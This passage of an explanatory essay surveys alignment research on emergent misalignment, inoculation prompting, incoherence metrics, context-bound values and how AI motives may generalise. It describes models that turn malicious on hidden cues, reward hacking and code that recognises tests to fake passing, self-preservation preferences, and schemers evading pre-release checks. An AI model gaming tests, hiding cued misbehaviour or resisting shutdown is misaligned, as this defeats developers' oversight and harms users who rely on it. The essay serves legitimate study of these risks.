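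| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even models trained on 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers in Python format. Raising the share from 20% to 90% added less than 3 percentage points to GPT-4o's rate, so diluting the bad data did more to limit where the misbehaviour appeared than to reduce it in Python-format answers. Other cues also triggered misaligned answers, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. When the team repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1 with bad security advice instead of code, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which users often make.

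Extending the earlier calculation about malicious assistants shows why dilution has this effect. Suppose training could produce three kinds of assistant: a decent one, one that is always malicious, and one that is malicious only around code, which starts out 100 times less likely than the always-malicious one. Flawed code favours both malicious kinds equally. But if an always-malicious assistant gives a harmless chat reply only half the time, each such reply in the data halves its odds against the other two. After seven of them, the assistant that is malicious only around code is the likelier malicious kind. Harmless chat never counts against it, because it behaves exactly like the decent one away from code, so only good code would lower its odds.

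Dubiński and colleagues similarly suggest that training can fit the bad data by changing the model's behaviour everywhere or only where certain features are present, and that benign data need not undo the second kind of change. Misalignment may be contained even without benign data in the mix. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes three families of models trained only on harmful examples with a cue, and their misalignment was contained too.

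### Two readings of one model

These results support the deflationary sceptic and the symmetry argument equally. The harmful disposition stayed close to the situations that produced it, and a model that is malicious only around fish or Python will have trouble pursuing any goal for long, because the malice disappears when the cue does. But the model's good behaviour also depended on context. It held for nearly every ordinary question, then lapsed because of a formatting instruction with no obvious connection to ethics.

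Limiting misalignment to a cue is reassuring only if the cue is rare or brief. A coding assistant works with Python all day, so malice tied to Python would be active most of the time.

Even when nine tenths of the training data was insecure code, the good examples in the remaining tenth were enough to keep GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions almost entirely free of misalignment. If good and bad dispositions generalised equally widely, one might expect the larger share of the data to determine those answers. But OpenAI's earlier training also favoured good behaviour, as it did in the quick repair of GPT-4o.

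The results also bear on Belrose and Pope's doubt that a network would easily learn a schemer's sharp switch in behaviour. Unlike the sleeper agents, the model in the code experiment was never trained on examples that paired its cue, the Python format, with harmful answers to general questions. The switch came from combining two datasets, which developers do routinely. This is still far from scheming, because the model responds to Python rather than to a lack of supervision, and nothing suggests that it behaves well elsewhere in order to deceive anyone.

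### Good training after bad

Developers might instead try to repair a damaged model. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that they had trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After that, 0.1% of answers were misaligned without the cue and 0.41% with it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Two of the eight questions accounted for most of the remaining misaligned answers.

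That is a small amount of misalignment, and much less than dilution left. The original set of insecure code has 6,000 examples, so mixing it with 10,000 conversations would make a dataset with about 38% insecure code. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with 20% to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers in Python format 22.3% to 25.0% of the time, more than 50 times as often as the repaired models. The calculation with three assistants doesn't predict this, since harmless chat should have had no effect on misalignment that appears only with code. The later chat training evidently changed how the model behaved around code as well. But it didn't remove all the misalignment, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 some still appeared on cue after training on about 43,000 conversations.

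Quick repairs warrant some suspicion in any case. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Giving the bad behaviour an excuse

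In the original insecure-code study, training on flawed code caused no visible misalignment if the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. Dubiński and colleagues retested this with GPT-4.1. When they wrapped the eight questions in a note about preparing class materials, the misalignment rate rose from near zero to 7.1%, even though the note also said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. With the same note, models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o models trained on the classroom data also stayed near zero, at 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

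Inoculation prompting uses this kind of excuse deliberately. Developers who expect bad behaviour in their training data add an instruction to behave that way, train on the data, and then remove the instruction. They hope the behaviour will stay tied to the instruction and not change the model's usual character. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude, after finding that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in realistic reinforcement learning.

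The team tried it on GPT-4.1 with insecure code and the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The resulting models seemed aligned without a system prompt. As expected, they misbehaved when the malicious instruction was restored, but they also did so when the system prompt called them a "maximally truth-seeking AI" or a direct, honest assistant. These harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code. Misalignment reached 31% across the prompts tested.

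In a stranger case, researchers trained models on a dataset with 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, among about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers shared an unusual format. When asked for their name in that format, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training largely stopped this in nine of ten runs, but restoring the instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the answer at a substantial rate, and "When roleplaying, be funny!" triggered it 90% of the time in some runs and never in others. With a differently worded training instruction, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the answer, so it's hard to predict how wide that range will be.

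Independent teams have since found the same pattern. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) inoculated three open models against dangerous advice about extreme sports. Misalignment was near zero without the training instruction and between 28.9% and 40.4% with it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a related method, where even a negated form of the instruction often triggered the bad behaviour.

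Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, asked why some prompts work as cues and others don't. They inoculated two open models against five kinds of bad advice. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training instruction. They then tried many other prompts and measured how closely the model's internal numbers just before it answered resembled their average during training. This similarity correlated with the rate of misalignment at 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Similarity between the texts of the prompts correlated less strongly, at 0.67 and 0.51.

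The difference was greater for a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. The internal measure reached 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity did slightly worse than chance. These results are correlations, so they don't prove that internal similarity causes the behaviour to return. But they fit the tank detector example, and they suggest that people would be poor at spotting dangerous prompts by reading them.

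### The model's own answers

Dubiński and colleagues wanted to know why inoculation seemed to work so well at Anthropic when it left such strong cues for misalignment in their own models. One difference is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers, while their models had learned from answers written elsewhere. To test whether this mattered, they built datasets of confidently wrong trivia answers, such as that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun, under an instruction to get trivia wrong. They trained some models on their own wrong answers and others on another model's. They did the same with insecure code and bad security advice, using a classroom excuse in place of the instruction. The table gives the misalignment rates when the test included the instruction or a similar excuse.

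| Model | Bad data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Wrong trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Wrong trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Wrong trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bad security advice | 11.6% | 0% |

Training on their own answers helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek a good deal but hardly helped Qwen. Qwen did benefit in a finer test, in which the researchers collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them by how improbable each was for the model they were about to train. Qwen's rate under the training instruction was 2.7% after training on the most probable answers and 15.8% after training on a much less probable set. DeepSeek's rate rose from 0.2% to 8.7% in the same comparison. One explanation is that probable answers require little change to the network, because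 the instruction alone would already have produced them.

Anthropic's models also write out their reasoning during training. DeepSeek's cued misalignment was 3.1% when it learned from Qwen's wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, and 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning. The reasoning may help because it repeats the excuse that the user wants a wrong answer. But Qwen still misbehaved 17.0% of the time after training on DeepSeek's answers and reasoning.

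Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, repeated part of the trivia experiment on Qwen and found 3 misaligned answers in 721 under harmless cues. This agrees with the original experiment, which also found little misalignment in that model under harmless cues, but it is a weak test of the larger claim because there was so little to reproduce.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

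A safety test usually consists of a fixed set of questions. If none of them contains the cue, asking each one a thousand times won't reveal the misalignment. A broader test that rarely includes the cue isn't much better. Suppose one test question in 1,000 mentions fishing, and the model misbehaves in 8.7% of its answers to those. Overall, it gives about one bad answer in 11,500, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. A shop that used the model to advise anglers would get a bad answer about once in every dozen questions.

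The remedies can make the tests less informative. Developers who inoculate a model train it with an instruction that they remove for the test, which makes the test less like the training. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examines seven such experiments and warns that researchers can misread the results unless they control for this difference. A lower score may mean that the bad disposition is weaker, or only that the test no longer triggers it.

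Testers who know what the bad data looked like can include its features in their questions, but they usually won't know. The Hitler results suggest that even a tester who knew the training instruction would not have guessed all the prompts that worked.

How often this happens in commercial models is still unknown. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models that are now old, using deliberately bad data and small training runs, and did no reinforcement learning. The remedies also reduced misalignment. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to ordinary questions and 65% of the time to questions that resembled code, far more than the diluted models did. A developer who rejected these remedies because they are imperfect would usually end up with a worse model.

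Still, the conditions for the problem are common. Commercial training data comes from many teams and suppliers, each with its own format, so a bad batch is likely to carry some incidental mark that could become a cue. The most realistic evidence comes from earlier work at Anthropic, which Dubiński and colleagues discuss. In that work, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, so the cue was the type of task.

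### Training with the cue present

If only good behaviour around the cue counts against a cued disposition, the obvious repair is to train the model to behave well when the cue is present. Gautam and colleagues sampled 200 answers that an inoculated model gave without its training instruction, then trained the model to give the same answers with the instruction present. One pass through these examples cut misalignment under the instruction by 96% to 100%. The same number of ordinary examples without the instruction reduced it only partly. Misalignment also fell to 4% or less under paraphrases of the instruction and indirect hints, but on two of the three datasets the bluntest requests for malice still produced misaligned answers.

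Dymkiewicz and colleagues offer a way to do this during the original training. They set aside 5% of the data, all known to be clean, and repeated it under many different harmless instructions until it made up a quarter of the training. The rest kept the usual inoculating instruction. This produced less misalignment than plain inoculation for all three kinds of harmful advice they tried. Bad examples wrongly sorted into the clean set let much more of the bad behaviour through, but clean examples left among the bad ones did little harm.

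The first repair requires developers to know the cue, and the second requires them to know that some of their data is bad. This kind of training can also have unintended effects in other situations. Gautam and colleagues successfully used their method to keep another model calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. But when the researchers followed a question with facts about a figure such as Hitler or Genghis Khan, the calmer model was much more willing to answer in character. Its average alignment score over five such figures fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100. The researchers think that training the model to stay calm under pushback had also taught it to cooperate with role play.

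## Measuring inconsistency across repeated runs and across settings

A model that behaves well until a cue appears is inconsistent across settings. Models are also inconsistent when nothing in the input changes, because they usually choose each word partly at random. Researchers call both kinds incoherence, but a model can have one without the other. Suppose one model refuses to help with a fraud half the time, both when it gives advice and when it acts as an agent. Its behavior is unpredictable from one attempt to the next, but its tendency to refuse is equally strong in both settings. Now suppose a second model always refuses as an adviser and always helps as an agent. Anyone who knows the setting can predict what it will do, but its restraint is context-bound, which is the kind of inconsistency the deflationary picture is about.

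### Repeating the same task

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less as if they were pursuing a single goal. He later helped test the idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models the same tasks many times and measured how consistent their errors were.

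They divide a model's error into bias, which is how far its average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how widely its results scatter around that average. For squared errors, the total is the square of the bias plus the variance. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

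In the fraud example, the right response is to refuse, so refusing counts as 1 and helping as 0. A model that refuses 90 times in 100 averages 0.9. Its bias is 0.1, or 0.01 when squared, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Variance therefore makes up 90% of its total error of 0.10.

| Refusals in 100 attempts | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 99% |
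| 90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Hägele and colleagues generally ran each task at least 30 times. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about risky behaviour by AI. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were good models in summer 2025 but are now old.

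The clearest result is that variance made up more of models' error on questions where they reasoned for longer and on tasks where they took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting each model's attempts into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. One commenter on LessWrong called the first result trivially obvious, since longer tasks are harder and models make more mistakes on them, but difficulty can't explain a difference between attempts at the same question. The comparison still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer on attempts that have already gone wrong.

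Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of questions. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

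A LessWrong commenter who defended the paper thought this experiment was relevant to goal misgeneralization. An AI whose skills carry over better than its aims should fail consistently, like the CoinRun agent, so scattered errors would be some evidence against goal misgeneralization. But the commenter still considered the results extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be confused rather than scheming.

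### A nearly perfect hot mess

The main critique is a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Its author imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. This model hardly ever errs, but it scores as almost completely incoherent because variance accounts for over 99.9% of its error. That score doesn't show that the model would be bad at pursuing a goal. By the same definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

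The fraud example shows the problem in a simpler form. When the result is yes or no and errors are squared, a model's incoherence on a question always equals its success rate, which is why the first and last columns of the table match. The score reflects the kind of errors a model makes but not how many, so a model whose restraint fails once in 100 attempts looks highly incoherent, while one that never refuses looks coherent.

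The measure also doesn't account for whether the variation serves a purpose. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is partly random. For example, a person should choose unpredictably in rock-paper-scissors against a good opponent, but the measure would score this as incoherent. Deception is a more serious problem. If a deceptive AI behaves well whenever researchers are measuring it, the only errors they record may be unintentional ones, which could be as random as anyone else's.

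The critic also accused the team of exaggerating the results on size. In most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell as model size increased on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect incoherence, which is another counting argument. Of all the possible systems of the general kind that includes language models, only a vanishingly small share steadily pursue one fixed objective. The critic's reply, written by Claude Opus 4.5, was that systems that produce grammatical English are vanishingly rare too. Developers are also working hard to build models that can stick to long tasks. The team's other, better reason is that small errors tend to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and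 an agent in the real world often can't undo what it has done.

One of the paper's authors replied that the team agreed with some of the criticism. The author conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, and suggested something like "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. "Coherence" could also mean making few errors, or making errors that fit together within a single attempt, and the team had not studied either of these. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

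In the revised paper, Hägele and colleagues use the narrower term "error-incoherence", and in their revised blog post they describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. In the paper's abstract, they still emphasise that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, which is true but gives a lopsided impression of the results.

Error-incoherence can't show whether a model's values are context-bound. The second model in the fraud example never refuses when acting as an agent, so all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is zero. Finding out that its restraint depends on the setting requires testing it in more than one.

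### Changing the setting

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, measured inconsistency across settings by giving models the same choices between two options in different writing tasks. The models wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or simply answered the question. They could reason about each choice as part of the writing task before making it. The main experiments used five models and more than 1.2 million choices.

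In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which of two countries has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. For each question, the researchers compared each model's choices between every pair of settings. In 37% of these comparisons, the choices differed by more than chance would explain. Rewording the instructions or changing the amount of randomness had much less effect in the one model checked for this. The shifts also had a pattern, with all five models favouring countries in the Global South more when writing a video blog script than they did on average.

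The second experiment tested values more relevant to safety, using 50 outcomes that included sums of money, lives saved in different regions, an AI gaining computing power, and the model itself stopping an attempt to shut it down. A model's overall ranking of the outcomes changed little between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings.

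The strength of the preferences shifted too. The researchers estimated how much each model valued one outcome relative to another. For a typical pair of outcomes, this ratio was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog script, and for none in the other settings.

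This is evidence for context-bound values, but mostly in close decisions. Every model put nuclear war and mass extinction near the bottom in every setting. An aligned value might therefore carry over well between settings if it only has to rule out disasters of that size, but might not if it has to weigh a life against another serious concern.

The results on self-preservation are also less clear than they first appear. Trhlik and colleagues count it among the least stable subjects, and its four outcomes moved up and down the full list. But three of the five models kept the four in the same relative order in every setting, and most of the reordering came from Mistral Small 4. Four outcomes are also too few to show much about a drive.

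More basically, these choices may not reflect the model's own values. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it thinks a Reddit user would choose, just as a speechwriter can write for two politicians without changing opinions. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it infers users expect. The difference may not matter much if the model also acts on the choice, but it matters for judging whether an AI has a stable aim.

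All five settings are also familiar kinds of writing task, so the experiment shows how much choices vary in ordinary use. An AI with unusual power would be well outside ordinary use.

### Two studies with similar numbers

Trhlik and colleagues also ran an exploratory study of traits in writing. Nine models wrote about 100 topics in the same five settings, and two classifiers scored the texts for six emotions and five aspects of personality. The researchers ranked the models on each trait in each setting and measured how well the five rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 0.2 when five rankings are unrelated. The mean across traits was 0.66. Surprise scored highest at 0.90 and fear lowest at 0.36, so the model that sounded most fearful in one setting was often not the most fearful in another.

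Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, seem to have found much more stability. They tested 20 models on 224 invented scenarios, each with two defensible options. One set measured whether a model leans toward obedience or personal freedom, and the other whether it leans toward sacred or secular values. When five of the models answered with and without written reasoning, they made the same choice 90% to 97% of the time.

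But this figure is the share of identical answers when the same model gets the same question, and reasoning first doesn't change the model's task. The figure therefore isn't comparable with a W of 0.66. The closer comparison is between the four roles in the scenarios. Depending on the scenario, the model advises a person, acts as an agent, chooses on someone's behalf, or judges what someone else did. Didenko and colleagues ranked the models separately for each role, and the agreement between those rankings was almost the same as in the writing study.

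| What the study ranked | Rankings compared | W | Average W for unrelated rankings | Average correlation between two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 emotions and personality traits | 5 settings | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Both value scales combined | 4 roles | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Obedience or freedom | 4 roles | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Sacred or secular | 4 roles | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Both value scales combined | English and Russian | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
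| Both value scales combined | 2 levels of randomness | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The two teams drew opposite conclusions from similar numbers mainly because they used different standards. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the rankings were the same in every setting and found that they weren't. Didenko and colleagues compared the agreement between rankings with what random rankings would produce, and found it was higher.

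Both teams also recognise that the gaps between the models matter. In the writing study, a typical model's trait score was only 0.3 percentage points from a reference text's, so a tiny change could reorder the models. The value scores in *GYROval* varied much more, from about 55% to 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, while models in the middle moved by as many as 14 places. Like the correlations for Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren, these rankings are weak evidence of how much any one individual changes.

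Other differences in method could bias the results in either direction. Each *GYROval* scenario belongs to one role, so some of the disagreement between roles comes from differences between the scenarios. The researchers estimated the size of this contribution and found that the roles still had an effect of their own. They also always showed the two options in the same order. Where they could tell which values each option expressed, the one expressing freedom or secular values came second about nine times in ten. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore appear to have stable values. A pilot test found no substantial effect of order, but the team didn't keep the details of the test. Trhlik and colleagues showed every pair in both orders.

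The values a model appears to hold also depend on how it expresses them. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five models everyday moral dilemmas. They inferred each model's values once from its short decisions and once from longer answers, in which they told the model to put its most important arguments first. The two sets were only weakly correlated. Asking for 5 arguments instead of 10 or 20 also changed the apparent priorities. These models are small and old, and the order of arguments in an essay is an indirect sign of what a model would do. Still, a forced choice between two options may make values look more settled than they are in longer answers.

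Repeated sampling can reveal stability that isn't visible in single answers. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models. They describe a model's answers as varying around a stable centre, so the average of thousands of answers is a good guide to the model's values even though a single answer may not be. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country in a large international survey. As with Epstein's averages of people's daily records, though, the result might not hold for a different kind of question.

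For safety, the most useful result in *GYROval* is how far the scores themselves moved between roles. Across all the models, 80% of answers favoured freedom or secular values when the model judged someone else's behaviour, compared with 57% when it acted as an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved by about 11 percentage points between its two most different roles on each scale, while a Russian model called A-vibe moved by 50 points on the sacred-secular scale. A developer who tests a model only as an adviser could misjudge how it will act as an agent, even if it keeps the same rank among other models.

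The evidence is mixed on whether better models are steadier. In the experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its setting and the smallest Llama model was the least. But in *GYROval*, the closely related Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three steadiest models across roles. The difference may be partly because Trhlik and colleagues counted shifts too large to be chance, which are easier to detect in a model that otherwise answers consistently. That can't fully explain it, though, because Sonnet 4.6 also had the largest typical change in how it valued one outcome against another.

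### Accidents or an AI that is harder to align

Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues expect AI to cause some "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and think it is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

An incoherent AI might also be harder to align, because if it can't stick to a bad goal, it may not be able to stick to a good one either. A developer who corrects its behaviour has less reason to expect the correction to last. This is the symmetry argument applied to random variation instead of differences between settings.

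The argument is weaker for random variation, because repeated runs can reveal and reduce it. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they averaged, and bias stayed the same. Combining runs could also make restraint more reliable. Suppose a model wrongly approves a harmful plan 10% of the time, at random. If a developer runs it five times and follows the majority, the plan will be approved less than 1% of the time. But if the model approves such plans whenever it acts as an agent, it will approve the plan in all five agent runs.

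Voting has limits even when errors are random. A system can consider a decision five times before acting, but it usually can't take an irreversible action five times and average the results. Voting also reinforces any bad tendency that already appears in most runs. An AI that favours gaining power in 60% of runs would favour it in about 68% of decisions made by majority vote over five runs. Developers have commercial reasons to make models steadier on long tasks, so the randomness that now disrupts bad plans may not last.

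An AI does not have to be very coherent to be dangerous, either. The hot-mess paper includes an earlier survey by Sohl-Dickstein, in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent ones were generally ranked as less coherent. One LessWrong commenter noted that by this standard a thermostat is more coherent than Google. Another suggested that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, but that a young civilisation of orcas would still be much safer living next to the worm. People waste a lot of their ability on conflicting aims but still have enough left to decide what happens to orcas. An AI could waste a larger share of its ability than people do and still get more done. This does not settle whether it would use some of that ability to make itself more consistent.

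The forecast of accidents also assumes that the training objective is right. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers, such as programming problems with automatic tests, and they don't think the training objectives for those tasks were seriously wrong. Where the objective is wrong, they worry that bias will dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will more reliably do what training rewarded. They therefore want relatively more research on badly chosen training goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. A coding model that has learned to fool its tests could be very consistent, so it would score as coherent if someone compared its work with what the developers wanted.

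## Whether patchy values become coherent as AI becomes more capable

Many pessimists accept that today's models have patchy values, but they expect further training or the AI's own thinking to merge these many narrow values into a few broad ones as AI becomes more capable. If they are right, the deflationary picture could be accurate now and still offer little reassurance about later systems.

### From many values to a few

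In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes how patchy values could become coherent. The title is his name for a process in which an agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to how general relativity made Newton's mechanics a special case of a wider theory.

His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. In milder cases, someone who cares about the people around them extends that concern to strangers, or a child who likes winning games grows up wanting large-scale achievements.

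Systematization competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping existing values and goals as they are. Utilitarianism, for example, gives clear answers where ordinary morality gives none, but most people find some of its conclusions hard to accept, so it appeals mainly to people who value simplicity far more than conservatism. Outside morality, people often feel little urge to systematize, and few try to derive their taste in food from a principle. Ngo thinks AIs may well systematize less than people do, because artificial networks have more room than brains to store separate values.

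Ngo still worries about it because of the values he expects the first very capable AIs to have. He expects some that people approve of, such as honesty and obedience, and others that people reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy or stockpiling resources. At first the AI would behave acceptably, since seizing power would conflict with many of its values. But curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling could merge into a desire for power over the world. Obedience and human morality could instead merge into a desire to do what people would have wanted, so Ngo doesn't think the process always ends badly.

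The danger is that a new, broad value can weaken the old ones. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever it helps. Ngo is therefore sceptical when people use shard theory to argue that AI risk is very low. The shards might form a coalition that leaves some with almost no influence.

The change might also come late. Ngo compares the AI to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning. Tests before the AI's release would have correctly found that it was mostly aligned at the time.

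Training can also make values narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. If an AI that likes acquiring resources is trained further in a setting where money is the only resource, it may end up caring only about money. This could make scheming less likely, because training may discard a hidden goal that rarely affects what the AI does.

### Why not leave the conflicts alone?

Several commenters on Ngo's essay doubted that an agent would have any reason to systematize its values. One imagined an agent that values three things and discovers a fourth that sums them up. It could use the fourth as a shortcut in planning and still care about the original three. Someone who loves two friends might work to improve the economy for their sake without coming to care about everyone in it. A preference for simplicity would have to be stronger than the agent's existing values to replace them.

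Ngo replied that existing values are often too vague to keep as they are. An honest agent will face cases where it is unclear what counts as lying, or where honesty conflicts with another rule, and it has to extend its values to cover them. Ngo expects capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

But another commenter asked why an agent would resolve such conflicts instead of just following whichever value feels stronger in the moment, as people often do. An agent could also settle each conflict by making an exception. A chess beginner learns a fixed value for each piece, and an expert learns the many positions in which those values are misleading, so greater skill can bring more exceptions. Someone pointed out in reply that the exceptions in chess all serve a single goal, which is to win. An AI trained on thousands of different tasks has no such goal,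 except perhaps to get a high score.

One commenter also doubted the human examples. He or she thought that many self-described utilitarians have not really changed their values, and that a somewhat confused verbal part of them is in conflict with the other parts. An AI might likewise state a single principle while its old habits still determine most of what it does.

These objections show that an agent free to leave its values alone won't necessarily systematize them. They are less reassuring about an AI still in training, because the training algorithm will change the AI whether or not it has a reason to change.

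### Three kinds of motive that training can't tell apart

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) argues that a motive gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to reinforce that motive.

They illustrate this with a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, for an AI that writes code. The AI's actions affect how many tests its code passes and how highly another model rates it. The tests and the rating together determine its reward. Reward strengthens the motives that led to it, which gives them influence over what the AI does after its release. Those actions affect the wider world, including how much power the AI has in the long run.

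Three kinds of motive would produce the best possible score in this setup:

- **Fitness-seeking.** The AI wants reward, or wants its motives to keep their influence after training.
- **Scheming.** The AI wants something that its influence would later help it get, such as a world full of paperclips, so it behaves well in training as a means to that.
- **A kludge, or patchwork of narrower motives.** The AI wants to pass tests in one setting and please the rating model in another, and these wants happen to add up to maximum reward.

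Suppose a task has ten tests and one of them is wrong. An AI whose only motive is to write correct code will pass nine, while one with any of the three kinds of motive above will pass all ten if it can. Training therefore favours the second AI over the one the developers wanted.

The patchwork is the closest of the three to the deflationary picture. Mallen and Shlegeris think it may give way to more general motives as training becomes more varied. An AI facing a new kind of task has no narrow motive suited to that task. If it can still work out what would score well, training will strengthen whatever general motive makes it act on that knowledge. But if developers use only a few scoring methods, one narrow motive for each may be enough. Narrow motives also let the AI act faster, because it doesn't have to think about why a high score matters.

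Variety helped the CoinRun agent learn the intended goal because the scoring was sound. If the scoring is often flawed, a high score is the only thing that training rewards in every task, whether or not the work is good.

Real training applies less pressure than this. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish training without learning certain ways to cheat because they never tried them. Developers also check models before release, and might, for example, credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that only wants reward will accept and be caught, but a schemer that wants to be released has a reason to refuse, so the check could miss it.

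In 2026 Mallen clarified that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of AI motives. He also expects motives to keep changing after release as AIs gain better memory and communicate more with one another, much as culture has changed what people want. Training may supply an AI's initial values, and Ngo's process may then rearrange them.

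### Which values would survive?

Suppose a model has a broad habit of honesty and a narrow habit of gaming tests. It tells the truth on every subject in conversation, but when it can't solve a programming task, it writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Its training included 950 conversations, in all of which it was honest, and 50 programming tasks, of which it solved 10 properly and gamed 40.

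Either of two simple rules could replace these habits. The first is "be honest", extended so that gaming a test counts as lying. This rule fits 960 of the 1,000 past decisions. The second is "do whatever scores best", which makes honesty a means to a high score. It fits all 50 programming tasks, plus every conversation where the honest answer also scored best.

If the honest answer scored best in 930 conversations, "do whatever scores best" fits 980 of the model's past decisions and summarizes them better than "be honest" does. If the graders often preferred flattery, so that honesty scored best in only 900, the same rule fits 950 and "be honest" is the better summary. Rewarding honesty more reliably in conversation therefore makes "do whatever scores best" fit the model's past decisions better. But rewarding flattery would be unwise, because further training would then gradually make the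 model less honest.

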